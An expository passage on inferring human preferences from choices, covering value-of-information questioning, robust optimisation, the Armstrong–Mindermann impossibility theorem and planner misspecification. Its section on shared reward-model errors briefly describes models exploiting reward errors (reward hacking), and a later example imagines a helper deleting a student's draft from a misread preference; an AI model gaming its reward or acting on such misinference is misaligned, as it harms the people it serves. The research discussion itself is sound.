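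Matching the model didn't always help. People who learned to judge by total reward followed the instructions well, but the rewards learned from their answers led to worse driving than those learned from the control group's answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the identification problems with total reward. The statistical tests probably make the effects look more certain than they are, because they compare individual answers, about 50 from each person, and each group had only 9 or 10 people.

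### Someone comparing two texts

The regret model reduces to Bradley–Terry when someone compares two finished responses to the same prompt. Both responses start from the same place, so V\*(start) cancels, and no further reward follows either one. The difference in regret therefore comes only from the difference in reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that most training of language models uses comparisons of this kind. The regret model could matter more for half-finished reasoning, long conversations or an agent's work in progress.

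It also can't explain cycles, because it is still a Bradley–Terry planner with a single score for each clip.

When people compare finished texts, their knowledge may matter more than their planning. Liu, Zeng and colleagues had people check comparisons in three ways and trained a reward model on each set. When people saw only the conversation and the two responses, the average benchmark score rose by 0.4 points. With notes on what a good response should contain, it rose by 1.1. With a full procedure including search engines and other language models, it rose by 3.2. The result suggests that many errors came from not knowing enough, although the benchmarks partly measure factual accuracy, which favours people who can look things up.

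Suppose such a judge compares two responses about the deposit, one correct but hesitant and the other wrong but confident. A planner model might have the judge check the law with probability 0.3 and then pick the correct response, and otherwise go by tone and pick the confident one 80% of the time. The correct response would then win only 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 44% of the time. A Bradley–Terry observer would conclude that people slightly prefer the wrong answer, and more comparisons would only make the observer more certain. If the judge checked the law 90% of the time, the correct response would win 92% of the time.

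A hasty judge's preferences could also form a cycle. Suppose A, B and C score 7, 8 and 9 for accuracy, and A has the best style and C the worst. A judge who overlooks accuracy differences of one point will choose A over B and B over C on style, but C over A on accuracy. This is Tversky's semiorder applied to texts instead of gambles. Tripathi and colleagues' results are compatible with it, since making a worse response more assertive misled the model judges most when that response had broken only one or two of its three instructions. But a judge who gave extra credit for confidence would show much the same pattern, and would never produce a cycle without noise.

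People may also answer strategically. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments in which people changed their answers when they believed a system would learn from them, sometimes overriding their own judgement to teach it a norm. Omar might prefer the legal explanation himself but choose the letter because he thinks most tenants need one. A reward model trained on his answer would learn what he wants the chatbot to do for other people. That may be more useful to the developer than his own taste, but it would be a mistake to use it to predict what Omar wants for himself.

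## Deciding what to ask and how to act under uncertainty about the reward

Suppose a friend wants to buy lunch for the walker who ate two donuts and one cafe meal. The model that allows for temptation gave a probability of 0.59 that the walker prefers the cafe, which leaves 0.41 for donuts. The right lunch earns 10 points and the wrong one earns 0, so the cafe meal is worth 5.9 points on average and the donut 4.1.

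A friend who remembered only the best guess, "prefers the cafe", would make the same choice. The probability matters when there are other options. A voucher for a smaller lunch at either restaurant, worth 7 points whatever the walker prefers, is a better choice than the cafe meal if the probability that the walker prefers the cafe is below 0.70. Someone who treated the best guess as certain would never buy the voucher and would see no reason to ask the walker anything.

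### What an answer is worth

Suppose the walker names the restaurant they really prefer 80% of the time. If they say "cafe", the probability that they prefer it rises to 0.85, and if they say "donut", it falls to 0.26. The friend should therefore buy whatever the walker names, and will be right 80% of the time. Asking raises the expected points from 5.9 to 8.0, so it is worthwhile if it costs less than 2.1 points. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, give the general formula:

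value of a question = average value of the best action after hearing the answer − value of the best action now

Where the friend asks can change the result.

| Where the friend asks | Chance of "donut" from a cafe-lover | Chance of "donut" from a donut-lover | Expected points |
|---|---|---|---|
| At home | 20% | 80% | 8.0 |
| Beside the donut shop, strong temptation | 80% | 80% | 5.9 |
| Beside the donut shop, weaker temptation | 70% | 95% | 5.9 |

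With strong temptation, the answer doesn't depend on what the walker prefers, so it leaves the probability at 0.59 and the question is worth nothing. With weaker temptation, the answer "cafe" raises the probability to 0.90 and "donut" lowers it to 0.51, but the friend should buy the cafe meal either way, so the question is still worth nothing.

The friend needs a model of the walker's planner to fill in this table. If the friend asks beside the shop when the walker is strongly tempted, but assumes that the walker answers as they would at home, the friend expects 8.0 points and gets about 4.5, which is worse than not asking.

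In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) prove that asking a question never lowers the expected reward of an ideal Bayesian agent if asking carries no penalty, because the agent can ignore the answer and act as it would have without it. The proof assumes that the agent has the right model of how people answer.

One method uses a language model to list what a user might want and to simulate how a user with each preference would answer a question. It asks the question only if the benefit outweighs the burden of asking. In simulated cooking tasks with hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk, it satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences when it had examples of other users to learn from. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions. In a separate question-answering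 test, a version that asked questions to reduce uncertainty used up to nine per request but never quite matched the accuracy the original reached with fewer than six. Programs played the users in both tests.

The value of a question also depends on the stakes. Dong and colleagues tested their method on two guessing games. A correct guess earned 1 point in the game about animals and 10 points in the game about medical diagnoses. A question that raises the chance of a correct guess by five percentage points is therefore worth 0.05 points in the animal game and 0.5 in the medical one. A rule such as "ask until you are 90% sure" applies the same threshold to both games despite this difference. Across these games and two other tasks, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

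Both methods look only one question ahead, so they can miss questions that are useful together. In the last row of the table, two independent answers of "donut" would lower the cafe's probability to 0.44, and the friend should then switch to donuts. Asking twice is worth 0.8 points, but a friend who considers one question at a time will never ask the first question.

### Pointing out a contradiction

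When Nadia's answers go in a circle, her friend could skip the modelling, show her the three answers and ask which one she wants to change. The friend wouldn't need a theory of why she contradicted herself, and she may know reasons that no amount of data on her choices would reveal.

One reply is that her earlier answers may already have had an effect. Suppose a person rewards an AI agent's actions while it learns, and the person's reward for a new action contradicts some earlier rewards. The new judgement is right, but the agent has already learned from the old ones. Its developers could record every reward, save regular copies of the agent, and retrain an earlier copy with corrected rewards, but this would be expensive for a large model.

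The reply shows that correcting a mistake late can take a lot of work, which is a reason to ask early. But the reply is much weaker when developers store the answers and fit the reward separately. If Nadia says that her answer on Monday was a slip, her friend can leave it out and recalculate, which lowers the probability of Reward 1 in the earlier example from 0.35 to 0.14. A language model already trained on the old reward would still need more training.

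More seriously, there may be nobody who can resolve the contradiction. Nadia, Omar and Priya each ranked the chatbot's responses consistently, and the rankings formed a circle only when the developers combined them. Nadia is also an imperfect planner when she corrects her answers, so she might take back whichever answer is easiest to give up, or the one she thinks her friend disagrees with.

For one person choosing a flat, asking is still the better default, because a question takes little time and the choice matters. But if a model of her answers suggests that she likes all three flats about equally, she has little to gain from resolving the circle in her answers. With 26 million comparisons from many people, developers can't ask about every contradiction, so they need a model to decide which ones to ask about.

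### Choosing the next question

One way to choose the next comparison is to pick the one with the largest information gain, the average reduction in uncertainty about the reward:

information gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer | reward)

H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability. The gain is large when different plausible rewards make different answers very likely. The gain is small for a choice between two options that are nearly equal under every plausible reward, because only noise makes the answer unpredictable.

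*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) uses such comparisons to fill gaps in what a person has taught a robot. Someone showing a robot arm how to carry coffee may keep the mug away from a laptop but ignore how close it gets to a person. A robot that treated every part of this demonstration as deliberate could misjudge how much distance from people matters. The method uses earlier work to detect which features the teacher neglected. It makes the prior flat for those features, keeps what the robot learned about the others, and sets the weights of irrelevant ones close to zero. Choosing questions by information gain then favours those about the neglected features, and the robot tells the person what to focus on.

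With simulated teachers, the new prior improved the robot's score by 13.0% on average after five questions, compared with standard active learning. The largest improvement was 30.8%. In a study with 12 people, the prior and the explanations each significantly improved the learned reward, and they worked better together. However, the researchers had told participants what the robot should prioritize and had given the robot the correct list of neglected features. If the list were wrong, the robot would discard something it had learned correctly.

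The explanations can also overemphasise a feature. In simulations with one neglected feature, performance peaked after a few questions and then declined. A person who attends only to the mug's distance from people reveals nothing about how to balance that against its distance from the laptop. One participant was also unsure how much to prioritise the feature over the others.

To calculate information gain, a system needs a sample of plausible reward functions. When the reward is a neural network, the usual way to get this sample is to train several networks, which is slow. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, instead let a single network's weights vary along only 200 directions. A Kalman filter, a standard tool for updating an estimate from noisy measurements, maintains a bell-shaped posterior over the weights' positions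 along those directions. The filter updates this posterior with each new answer without reprocessing the old ones.

On 12 simulated control tasks with 60 comparisons each, this method was about five times faster than training five networks, and it predicted new answers at least as well. The answers came from a program that followed the Bradley–Terry model. When Zhou and Biyik used answers from crowd workers, none of the methods they compared did well. They attribute this to differences between the workers, which a posterior with a single peak can't represent. Another possible cause is that the workers didn't choose as the Bradley–Terry model assumes.

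Well-chosen questions can't compensate for a reward model that is too simple. In simulations for *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026), a linear reward model stopped improving while its error rate on preferences was still above 10%, but a more flexible model kept improving.

A researcher can also choose tasks that reveal how someone plans. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues, 2026) uses a tree of hidden rewards. A player gives up 1 point to uncover each reward, then picks a path. The simulated players planned one, two or three steps ahead. In a two-level tree they all behaved alike, so an observer trying to infer how far ahead they planned was right only a third of the time, no better than guessing. In a five-level tree, the observer was always right after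 five games. That score probably comes from very few cases, because every score in that test is a multiple of one third. In another test with finer-grained scores, accuracy was 69% for five levels and 72% for six.

Deeper trees weren't better for every purpose, since smaller ones often provided more information per click. In the donut town, how much an observer can learn from a route similarly depends on the layout. If Donut North closed, Alice and Beth would take the same road to the cafe, and an observer couldn't tell from their routes which of them was naive.

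An assistant can also learn by proposing a change and seeing whether the person accepts it. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, assume that people find large changes harder to check and so reject them more often:

P(accept) = logistic(κ × (gain − ρd²))

The gain is how much better the person would find the result, and d is the size of the change. The parameter ρ measures how much the effort of checking puts them off, and κ plays the role of β. If κ = 1, ρ = 0.5 and the gain equals d, the person accepts a change of size 2 half the time. The assistant would learn most about ρ by proposing a change of size about 3, which the person would accept only about 17% of the time. An assistant that proposed only changes the person was likely to accept would be slow to learn how large a change they can handle. One that ignored the effort of checking might mistake a rejection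 for dislike of the change.

In a simulated task where checking was hard, an assistant that planned two proposals ahead reached the user's preferred goal in 51.5% of runs, compared with 21.5% for one that looked only one proposal ahead. In a second simulation, where a first proposal could test what the user wanted, the rates were 81.5% and 55.0%. Planning further ahead did not help when checking was easy. The simulated users followed the formula that the assistant assumed, so the method still needs to be tested with people.

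### Acting on the average or on the bad cases

The friend eventually has to buy lunch, even if some uncertainty remains. The simplest rule is to maximise the average reward over the posterior. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, combine this with attention to the bad cases:

score = λ × (average reward) + (1 − λ) × (average reward in the worst cases)

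The worst cases might be the worst 5% of the posterior, and their average is called the conditional value at risk. With λ = 1 only the overall average counts, and with λ = 0 only the worst cases do.

Suppose the voucher buys a lunch worth 5 points instead of 7. The cafe meal now has the higher average, 5.9, but scores 0 in the worst 5% of cases, while the voucher still scores 5. The friend should buy the voucher if λ is below about 0.85.

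Maximising average reward can expose someone to rare, large losses. In an example from Brown and colleagues, a factory can pay to replace a machine's parts or let the machine age, which costs little on average but occasionally costs a great deal. Maximising the average means never replacing the parts, while a more cautious rule avoids most of the large losses in exchange for a slightly lower average reward. Never replacing the parts may be correct if the reward numbers already reflect how bad a large loss would be, but those numbers are uncertain too, and a factory that goes bankrupt can't benefit from the good years. Averaging also requires every candidate reward to use the same scale, because one with numbers ten times larger has ten times the influence.

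Pure caution can make a system useless. Brown and colleagues mention a driverless car that never merges onto a busy highway. It can also be unclear which action is cautious. In another example, a demonstrator walks only on white squares, so the penalty for red squares is uncertain. An agent that guards against a low total reward takes a shortcut across a red square, because white squares might carry a penalty too. If it instead guards against doing worse than the demonstrator, it avoids red squares completely.

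### When the posterior is confident and wrong

Both rules fail if the posterior is confident and wrong, which can happen when the assumed planner doesn't match the person. Fred smoked on 29 days out of 30, so an observer who models him as a softmax planner is virtually certain that he prefers smoking. Even the worst 5% of that posterior consists almost entirely of rewards under which he wants the cigarette, so a cautious assistant would fetch it as readily as one that acted on the average. The assistant would also calculate that asking Fred was worth almost nothing.

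Developers often train several reward models and treat disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty. This doesn't help if all the models make the same mistake, as they would if they all learned from Fred's smoking with a Bradley–Terry planner. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that the models' scores alone can't reveal a shared error. Each score is the response's true quality plus an error. If the true quality were one point lower and every model's error one point higher, the scores would not change.

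Averaging several models reduces only the errors they don't share. By a formula Afrin and Shihab use, averaging five models whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 removes 16% of the error variance. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows that larger ensembles can approach the best achievable result if their errors are unbiased and independent. But models fine-tuned from the same base often share errors.

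Results on caution in language models are mixed. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) studies a system that generates N responses and picks one by its reward score minus a penalty for uncertainty. It proves that the penalty improves the choice in a simplified setting, and that the improvement grows with N. The proof assumes that the learned reward is wrong only about irrelevant features, which isn't true for the observer who misreads Fred. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) finds that conservative training on a fixed dataset can make a model exploit errors in its reward more when it later learns from new responses.

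Detecting a shared error requires evidence from outside the reward models, such as a judgement reached in a different way or a program that can verify an answer. In Fred's case, the assistant could ask him what he wants at a time when he has no craving. It would have to ask routinely, because it would never estimate that the question was worth asking.

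## Why choices alone cannot separate the planner from the reward

Asking Fred what he wants when he has no craving is useful only if his calm answers are a better guide to his wants than his smoking is. Most people would assume they are, but no record of Fred's behaviour, however long, could prove it. Every inference from choices to wants depends on an assumption like this.

### Three explanations of a donut

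Theo passes a donut shop every day and always buys a donut. At least three combinations of planner and reward predict this perfectly. In all of them, walking past the shop is worth 0.

| Explanation | Planner | Reward for a donut | What a helper should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theo loves donuts | Picks the option with the highest reward | 1 | Bring him donuts |
| Theo hates donuts | Picks the option with the lowest reward | −1 | Keep donuts away from him |
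| Theo has a habit | Buys a donut whatever the reward | 0 | Nothing |

Each explanation gives every observed donut choice a probability of 1, so Bayes' rule never changes the relative probabilities of the explanations. An observer who starts out thinking the explanations are equally likely will still think so after seeing ten thousand of these choices.

The softmax formula also allows the seemingly absurd possibility that Theo tends to pick what he likes least, because its predictions depend only on β times the difference in reward. If β is 1 and a donut is worth 2 points more than walking past, Theo behaves exactly as he would if β were −1 and a donut were worth 2 points less. Softmax models exclude the second possibility by requiring β to be at least zero, but no data could justify that requirement.

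Observing more varied choices does not remove the need for assumptions about how people plan. Fred's nicotine patches were evidence that he wanted to quit only if we assume that people usually buy things that serve their wants. Someone who loved smoking, but acted against their own wants except when a craving struck, would buy the patches too.

### The impossibility theorem

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove the general result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They assume the observer knows the person's whole policy, meaning what the person would do in every possible situation, which is the most that behaviour could reveal. They count any function from rewards to policies as a planner. For every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward, because a planner can ignore the reward and always return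 the same policy, as Theo's habit does. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

This problem is worse than the degeneracy Ng and Russell found. An observer who knows that someone plans perfectly can narrow down the rewards by watching them in more environments, until only the scale and zero point, which don't affect choices, remain uncertain. More environments don't help when the planner is unknown, because the policy already covers every situation.

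Hedging doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose a donut is worth 1 to Theo and going without is worth −1, or the other way round. A helper who always brings a donut loses 2 points, compared with the best choice, if it has the wrong reward. A helper who tosses a coin loses 1 point on average whichever reward is right, and no other strategy has a better worst case. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem that, whatever the helper does, some reward function makes its loss at least half of the largest loss possible.

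### Why simplicity doesn't rescue the inference

Scientists face a similar problem because infinitely many theories fit any set of data. They usually prefer the simplest one. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a standard formal version of this rule, which measures something's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Their argument has four steps.

1. Take any planner and reward that fit Theo's behaviour. Running the planner on the reward produces his policy, so a program for the pair needs only a short extra instruction to become a program for the policy. No pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy itself.
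2. A few extra lines turn a program for the policy into any of the three explanations in the table. For the donut-lover, the lines give a reward of 1 to whatever Theo does in each situation and 0 to everything else, then tell the planner to pick the highest immediate reward.
3. All three are therefore about as simple as any explanation of his behaviour can be.
4. A realistic explanation also has to specify which of Theo's actions are mistakes, and how bad they are. This probably makes it longer.

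Suppose the policy takes a million bits to describe, the habit explanation adds 100 bits, and a realistic explanation adds 5,000. The usual simplicity prior halves the probability for each extra bit, so the habit explanation starts out 2⁴⁹⁰⁰ times as probable as the realistic one.

The fourth step is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it with examples such as anchoring, where irrelevant numbers influence a decision. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A realistic account of these people would have to specify how strong the effect was for each person, and why it was stronger for chocolate than for wine. Someone may find a short recipe for extracting such details from behaviour, but the first three steps would still hold, so the realistic explanation could be at most slightly shorter than the habit explanation.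 Pairing a planner that does the opposite with a reward whose sign is reversed would also explain the same behaviour at almost the same length.

The result depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the realistic explanation is a single character, but only if they already knew that explanation. Penalising slow programs doesn't help either, because the habit explanation runs as fast as the policy. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex excludes all three explanations in the table, but still allows a mixture in which Theo acts from habit in half of all situations and plans perfectly in the rest.

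### Where the missing assumptions come from

Separating the planner from the reward requires what Armstrong and Mindermann call "normative assumptions", which are assumptions about which rewards are plausible and what counts as roughly rational. Observation alone can't supply them. Examples include requiring β to be at least zero, treating hyperbolic discounting as an error rather than part of what the walker wants, and preferring one reading of Tversky's Subject 1 over the other.

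Other people are one source of the assumptions needed to separate the planner from the reward. People often agree about what someone else wants, even though the theorem applies to them too, so they must share some assumptions beyond simplicity. Evans and colleagues relied on these shared assumptions when they compared their model with onlookers' judgements.

The process that produces the behaviour is another possible source of evidence about the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player with a full house, which only one hand could beat. Her opponent is betting very confidently, and she calls. She may want the money and think, from the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing and think, from his confidence, that he has the better hand. The two rewards are exact opposites in this situation, yet both lead her to call.

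If the player were a program, its code could show which explanation is right. One version would calculate the chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above one half. The other would estimate the chance from the opponent's manner and call if it was below one half. But we would have to know that a variable named "chance of winning" really represents that chance. With a human player, we would have to find what represents it in her brain.

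### Learning the planner from data

Researchers could train a neural network to imitate how people plan instead of guessing which biases they have. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried this with simulated people in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. They assumed that a person plans the same way in similar tasks. A person who minimises reward also satisfies that assumption, so they also assumed either that the observer knows the person's reward in some tasks or that the person is close to optimal.

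The tasks were random 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried a reward or penalty. The network took a map and a reward function and returned a policy. The six types of simulated planner were a perfect one, a naive discounter, a sophisticated discounter, a short-sighted one, and two that were overconfident or underconfident about where their moves would lead. Each type was simulated with and without softmax noise, for a total of twelve planners.

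For the version with known rewards, the researchers trained the network on 7,000 policies and the rewards behind them. They then froze it and searched for the rewards that best explained another 1,000 policies. For the near-optimal version, they first trained the network to imitate perfect planners, then adjusted the network and the rewards together to fit the simulated person. Each score below is the share of the maximum true reward that a perfect planner would earn by pursuing the inferred reward.

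| Method | All twelve planners | Perfect planner | Naive discounter with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes perfect planning | 67.0% | 87.3% | 52.8% |
| Network that assumes softmax planning | 79.7% | 73.9% | 77.3% |
| Learned planner, some rewards known | 89.5% | 86.9% | 98.5% |
| Learned planner that starts near-optimal | 86.4% | 88.5% | 75.8% |
| Learned planner with neither extra assumption | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
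| Exact planning without a network | 71.9% | 98.1% | 47.7% |

The learned planner with neither extra assumption illustrates the theorem. It was useless at finding rewards but good at predicting behaviour. When the researchers moved the walls and left the rewards in place, it predicted 72% of the perfect planner's moves, compared with 62% for the version that was given some of the rewards.

On average, learning the planner worked better than assuming the wrong one, but a neural network only approximates a planner. When the simulated person planned perfectly, exact calculation scored about ten points higher than either successful learned version. Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from approximation is much larger than the benefit of learning biases. Their averages favour learning more than that conclusion suggests, because exact calculation did very badly on several of the noisy planners.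 An exact planner that allowed for noise would be a stronger comparison. The simulated people also had the same bias in every grid, whereas real people probably have different biases in different tasks.

### Hard decisions reveal more than easy ones

In some settings, modest assumptions are enough to identify a preference precisely. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, consider an emergency doctor who has to decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Let c be the cost of treating someone needlessly and 1 − c the cost of missing a heart attack. If the probability of a heart attack is q, then

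average cost of treating = (1 − q) × c

average cost of not treating = q × (1 − c)

Treating is the better choice whenever q is greater than c. A doctor who treats patients at 12% risk but not at 8% must therefore have a c between 0.08 and 0.12, which means considering a missed heart attack roughly 7 to 12 times as bad as a needless treatment.

If tests always gave a definite answer, every doctor would treat exactly the patients who were having heart attacks, whatever their c. Only uncertain cases reveal the trade-off, and those near the doctor's threshold reveal the most. Laidlaw and Russell prove that the observer can estimate c to within ε, with probability 1 − δ, from

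ln(2/δ) / (p × ε) decisions

where p measures how common cases near the threshold are. If the patients' probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then p = 1, and 185 decisions are enough to estimate c to within 0.02 with 95% confidence. If cases near the threshold are ten times rarer, the observer needs 1,845.

The same formula applies to an imperfect planner, such as a doctor who looks only at blood pressure and heart rate, as long as the observer knows this and the doctor makes the best use of those two measurements. If the observer doesn't know what the doctor ignores, the observer needs to see more decisions, and a further technical condition must hold.

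This result is compatible with the impossibility theorem because it relies on normative assumptions, namely that the doctor prefers right decisions to wrong ones and chooses to minimise the average loss. The observer also has to know the true probabilities, because a doctor who overestimated the risk of a heart attack would look just like a doctor who cared more about missing one.

### When mistakes are informative

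Biases can also make behaviour reveal more about the reward. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated drivers who had to merge into traffic. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars however much they cared about speed. Drivers who planned only three or five steps ahead did the same if they cared little about speed, but swerved off the road to overtake if they cared a lot. Only the short-sighted drivers' behaviour therefore depended on how much they cared about speed.

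There were four possible rewards, so a guess would give the true one a probability of 25%. After watching the far-sighted driver, the observer typically still gave it 25%. The probability rose to 44% for drivers who planned five steps ahead and 50% for those who planned three. In small random problems, all but one of the biases that Chan and colleagues tried were, at some strength, more informative about the reward than perfect rationality.

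The observer benefits only if it knows which bias the driver has. Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot. Their results come from simulations, so this would need testing on people, who may not be able to imitate a bias consistently.

### What a hyperbolic discounter reveals

Even an observer who knows exactly how someone discounts may not learn enough to help them. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives the example of a gym. Buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and the benefits afterwards have a reward of 30. Under hyperbolic discounting with k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, so a naive discounter buys the membership. Once they are at the gym, exercising is worth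 −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they go home.

Skalse and Abate study naive and sophisticated discounters who choose by softmax. They prove that even with unlimited data, we can learn only how much more such a person values one action than another in each situation, not how good the situation is overall. This is enough to find the best policy for an exponential discounter at that person's discount rate, but it usually isn't enough to find the policy that would be best for a hyperbolic discounter if they discounted exponentially or not at all.

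To see why, compare the first gym-goer with someone who enjoys buying a membership (1 point) and exercising (2 points) but feels terrible afterwards (−6 points).

| | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Value of buying a membership, at the start | −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 | 1, by planning to go home |
| Value of exercising, at the gym | −16 + 30/2 = −1 | 2 − 6/2 = −1 |
| Undiscounted value of exercising, at the gym | −16 + 30 = 14 | 2 − 6 = −4 |

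Going home is worth 0 to both people, so two naive softmax choosers with these values behave identically at every β. But if the undiscounted values reflect what they want, a helper should encourage the first person to exercise and the second to go home. Their choices at the gym reveal only the value of exercising plus half the value of the aftermath, but the helper needs the full sum. The choices of someone who didn't discount would reveal that sum directly.

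The problem extends beyond gyms. Skalse and Abate prove that in nearly every environment that always comes to an end, and for every true reward, another reward predicts the same behaviour but has a different best policy. The exception is when the helper and the person discount the next step by the same factor. In the gym example, the helper could get around the problem by asking both people how they felt the day after exercising, but would then have to trust their answers.

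### When the assumed planner is slightly wrong

An observer who is wrong about what someone wants can predict their behaviour better than one who is right about it but slightly wrong about how the person plans. Suppose a student revises for 99 days and takes an exam on day 100. One observer thinks the student enjoys revising, so they mispredict only the last day. Another correctly thinks the student wants to pass, but has a slightly wrong model of the student's planning and expects three days off that never happen. If both observers assign 99% probability each day to the action they expect, the record is 9,801 (99²) times more probable under the first observer's account than under the second's. The first observer's mistake becomes obvious only when circumstances change. If the college offered the exam early, this observer would expect the student to keep revising instead of taking it, and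 might offer the wrong help.

Assuming the wrong bias can be as harmful as assuming none. Shah and colleagues describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but misses the deadline because they misjudged how long the work would take. An observer who tried to explain everything by hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and a helper might then delete the draft to let the student enjoy writing it again.

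In simulations by Chan and colleagues, an observer who treated a biased person as a softmax planner could do worse than one who ignored the behaviour and kept the prior. An observer who assumed the right type of bias, even at the wrong strength, often did much better than the softmax observer.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, ask how much a small error in the assumed planner can distort the inferred reward. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, when both rank all policies in the same order, to 1, when the rewards are exact opposites. The size of the distortion depends on what the observer gets wrong about the planner.

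A wrong β causes no error by this measure, because it only rescales the reward. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), an earlier paper by the same researchers, contains the proof. β mattered to Nadia's friend because the two candidate rewards had fixed scales, whereas here the reward can take any scale.

A wrong discount rate is much more dangerous. However small the mistake, the observer can't guarantee a distance below 0.5, which is a very large error. The same is true if the observer is slightly wrong about where actions lead.

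A small error about how someone plans can lead to a wrong recommendation when the inferred rewards are large and almost cancel. Suppose someone multiplies tomorrow's rewards by 0.90 and slightly prefers to skip a party, because going would lower their total by 0.5. An observer who thinks the multiplier is 0.91 could explain this choice by assigning 90.5 points to the party and −100 to tomorrow's hangover, since 90.5 − 0.91 × 100 = −0.5. But with the correct multiplier, the same rewards give 90.5 − 0.90 × 100 = 0.5, so a helper would recommend the party.

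An error of 0.01 reversed the advice because the observer considered a 100-point hangover possible. If no reward could exceed 10 points, the same error would shift the total by at most 0.1. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the possible rewards might avoid some of their negative results, though the true reward would still have to be among those allowed.

Small errors in the recorded behaviour can also matter. If β is 1 and a donut is worth 0.001 more to Theo than a salad, he buys the donut 50.025% of the time. If it is worth 0.001 less, he buys it 49.975% of the time. A small error in the recorded frequency could therefore lead us to infer the opposite reward. Skalse and Abate prove that softmax planners, and all others whose behaviour changes smoothly with the reward, are vulnerable to errors like this. The mistake would hardly matter in Theo's case, because he barely cares which he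 gets, but their measure doesn't account for how much is at stake.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They too prove that a tiny error in the planner can cause a large error in the reward, at least when the possible actions are continuous. But their construction changes the person's behaviour at exactly the actions in the dataset, which a real bias is unlikely to do. They then prove that under a condition called strong log-concavity,

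average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the true and assumed planners

Here c measures how sharply behaviour distinguishes one reward from another, and the divergence is the KL divergence. Roughly, the condition requires that making chocolate more rewarding never makes someone who prefers chocolate prefer vanilla instead. If it holds, halving the divergence halves the maximum error. The limit on the error caused by a wrong discount rate is then proportional to how far off the rate is.

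Hong and colleagues tested this in grid worlds, where they inferred the reward at the goal, and in a spacecraft-landing game, where they inferred the position of the landing pad. They simulated people who were short-sighted, misjudged the effects of their actions, or were still learning the game. When a planner differed only slightly from the assumed one, the error in the inferred reward was small. They also trained a program to imitate ten real players, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching the pad. As the assumed planner moved from near-perfect play towards this imitation, the error in the inferred pad position shrank.

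The two sets of results differ because the researchers ask different questions. Hong and colleagues test cases with one unknown number and assume that a single value fits the data best. Skalse and Abate allow any reward function, and object that two numerically close rewards can still lead to opposite actions, as Theo's do. Small errors in the planner are therefore fairly safe when only a few numbers are unknown and each clearly affects behaviour, but dangerous when the observer considers many rewards that are hard to tell apart from behaviour. A neural network trained as a reward model can represent a huge range of rewards, so the optimistic results are less reassuring for it.

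### What if there is no reward to find?

Theo may not even have a reward function. Appetite, habit, plans and other people's expectations all affect what he does, and they may not combine into a single number for each outcome. If they don't, there may be no fact about which of his choices are mistakes.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that any realistic account of a person's reward also contains information about whoever drew it up. They cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another study, people disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The order of the questions can also change what people say they value. A sceptic could argue that there is nothing to know about what a person wants beyond these conflicting judgements.

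Bayesian inference over rewards can't discover by itself that a person has no reward function, because every hypothesis in its prior is a reward function. Suppose Nadia is torn between a job near her parents and a job abroad, and picks each about half the time. A softmax observer would conclude that she values them equally. If she did, an extra £500 a year for one of them should make her choose it more often. If she still picks each about half the time, she may be unable to rank the two jobs. The observer would instead conclude that £500 means almost nothing to her, and might then give her bad advice about her rent.

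A defender of the method can accept most of this and reply that a reward function can be a summary that a helper uses for a particular decision, and needn't describe something in Theo's head. The summary is good if Theo and the people who know him would accept the results. His friends choose presents for him without a theory of what he ultimately wants. A helper that refused to attribute any wants to him would still have to decide whether to bring donuts.

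This reply is most convincing when all the plausible normative assumptions lead to the same action. Hardly anyone, for example, would interpret Fred's smoking as a wish for lung cancer. When the assumptions disagree, the helper can keep several and give each a probability, such as 0.6 for the view that Fred's calm plans show what he wants and 0.4 for the view that his choices in the moment do. If both views predict his behaviour equally well, watching him will never change these probabilities, so someone has to choose them, and Fred has the best claim to do so.

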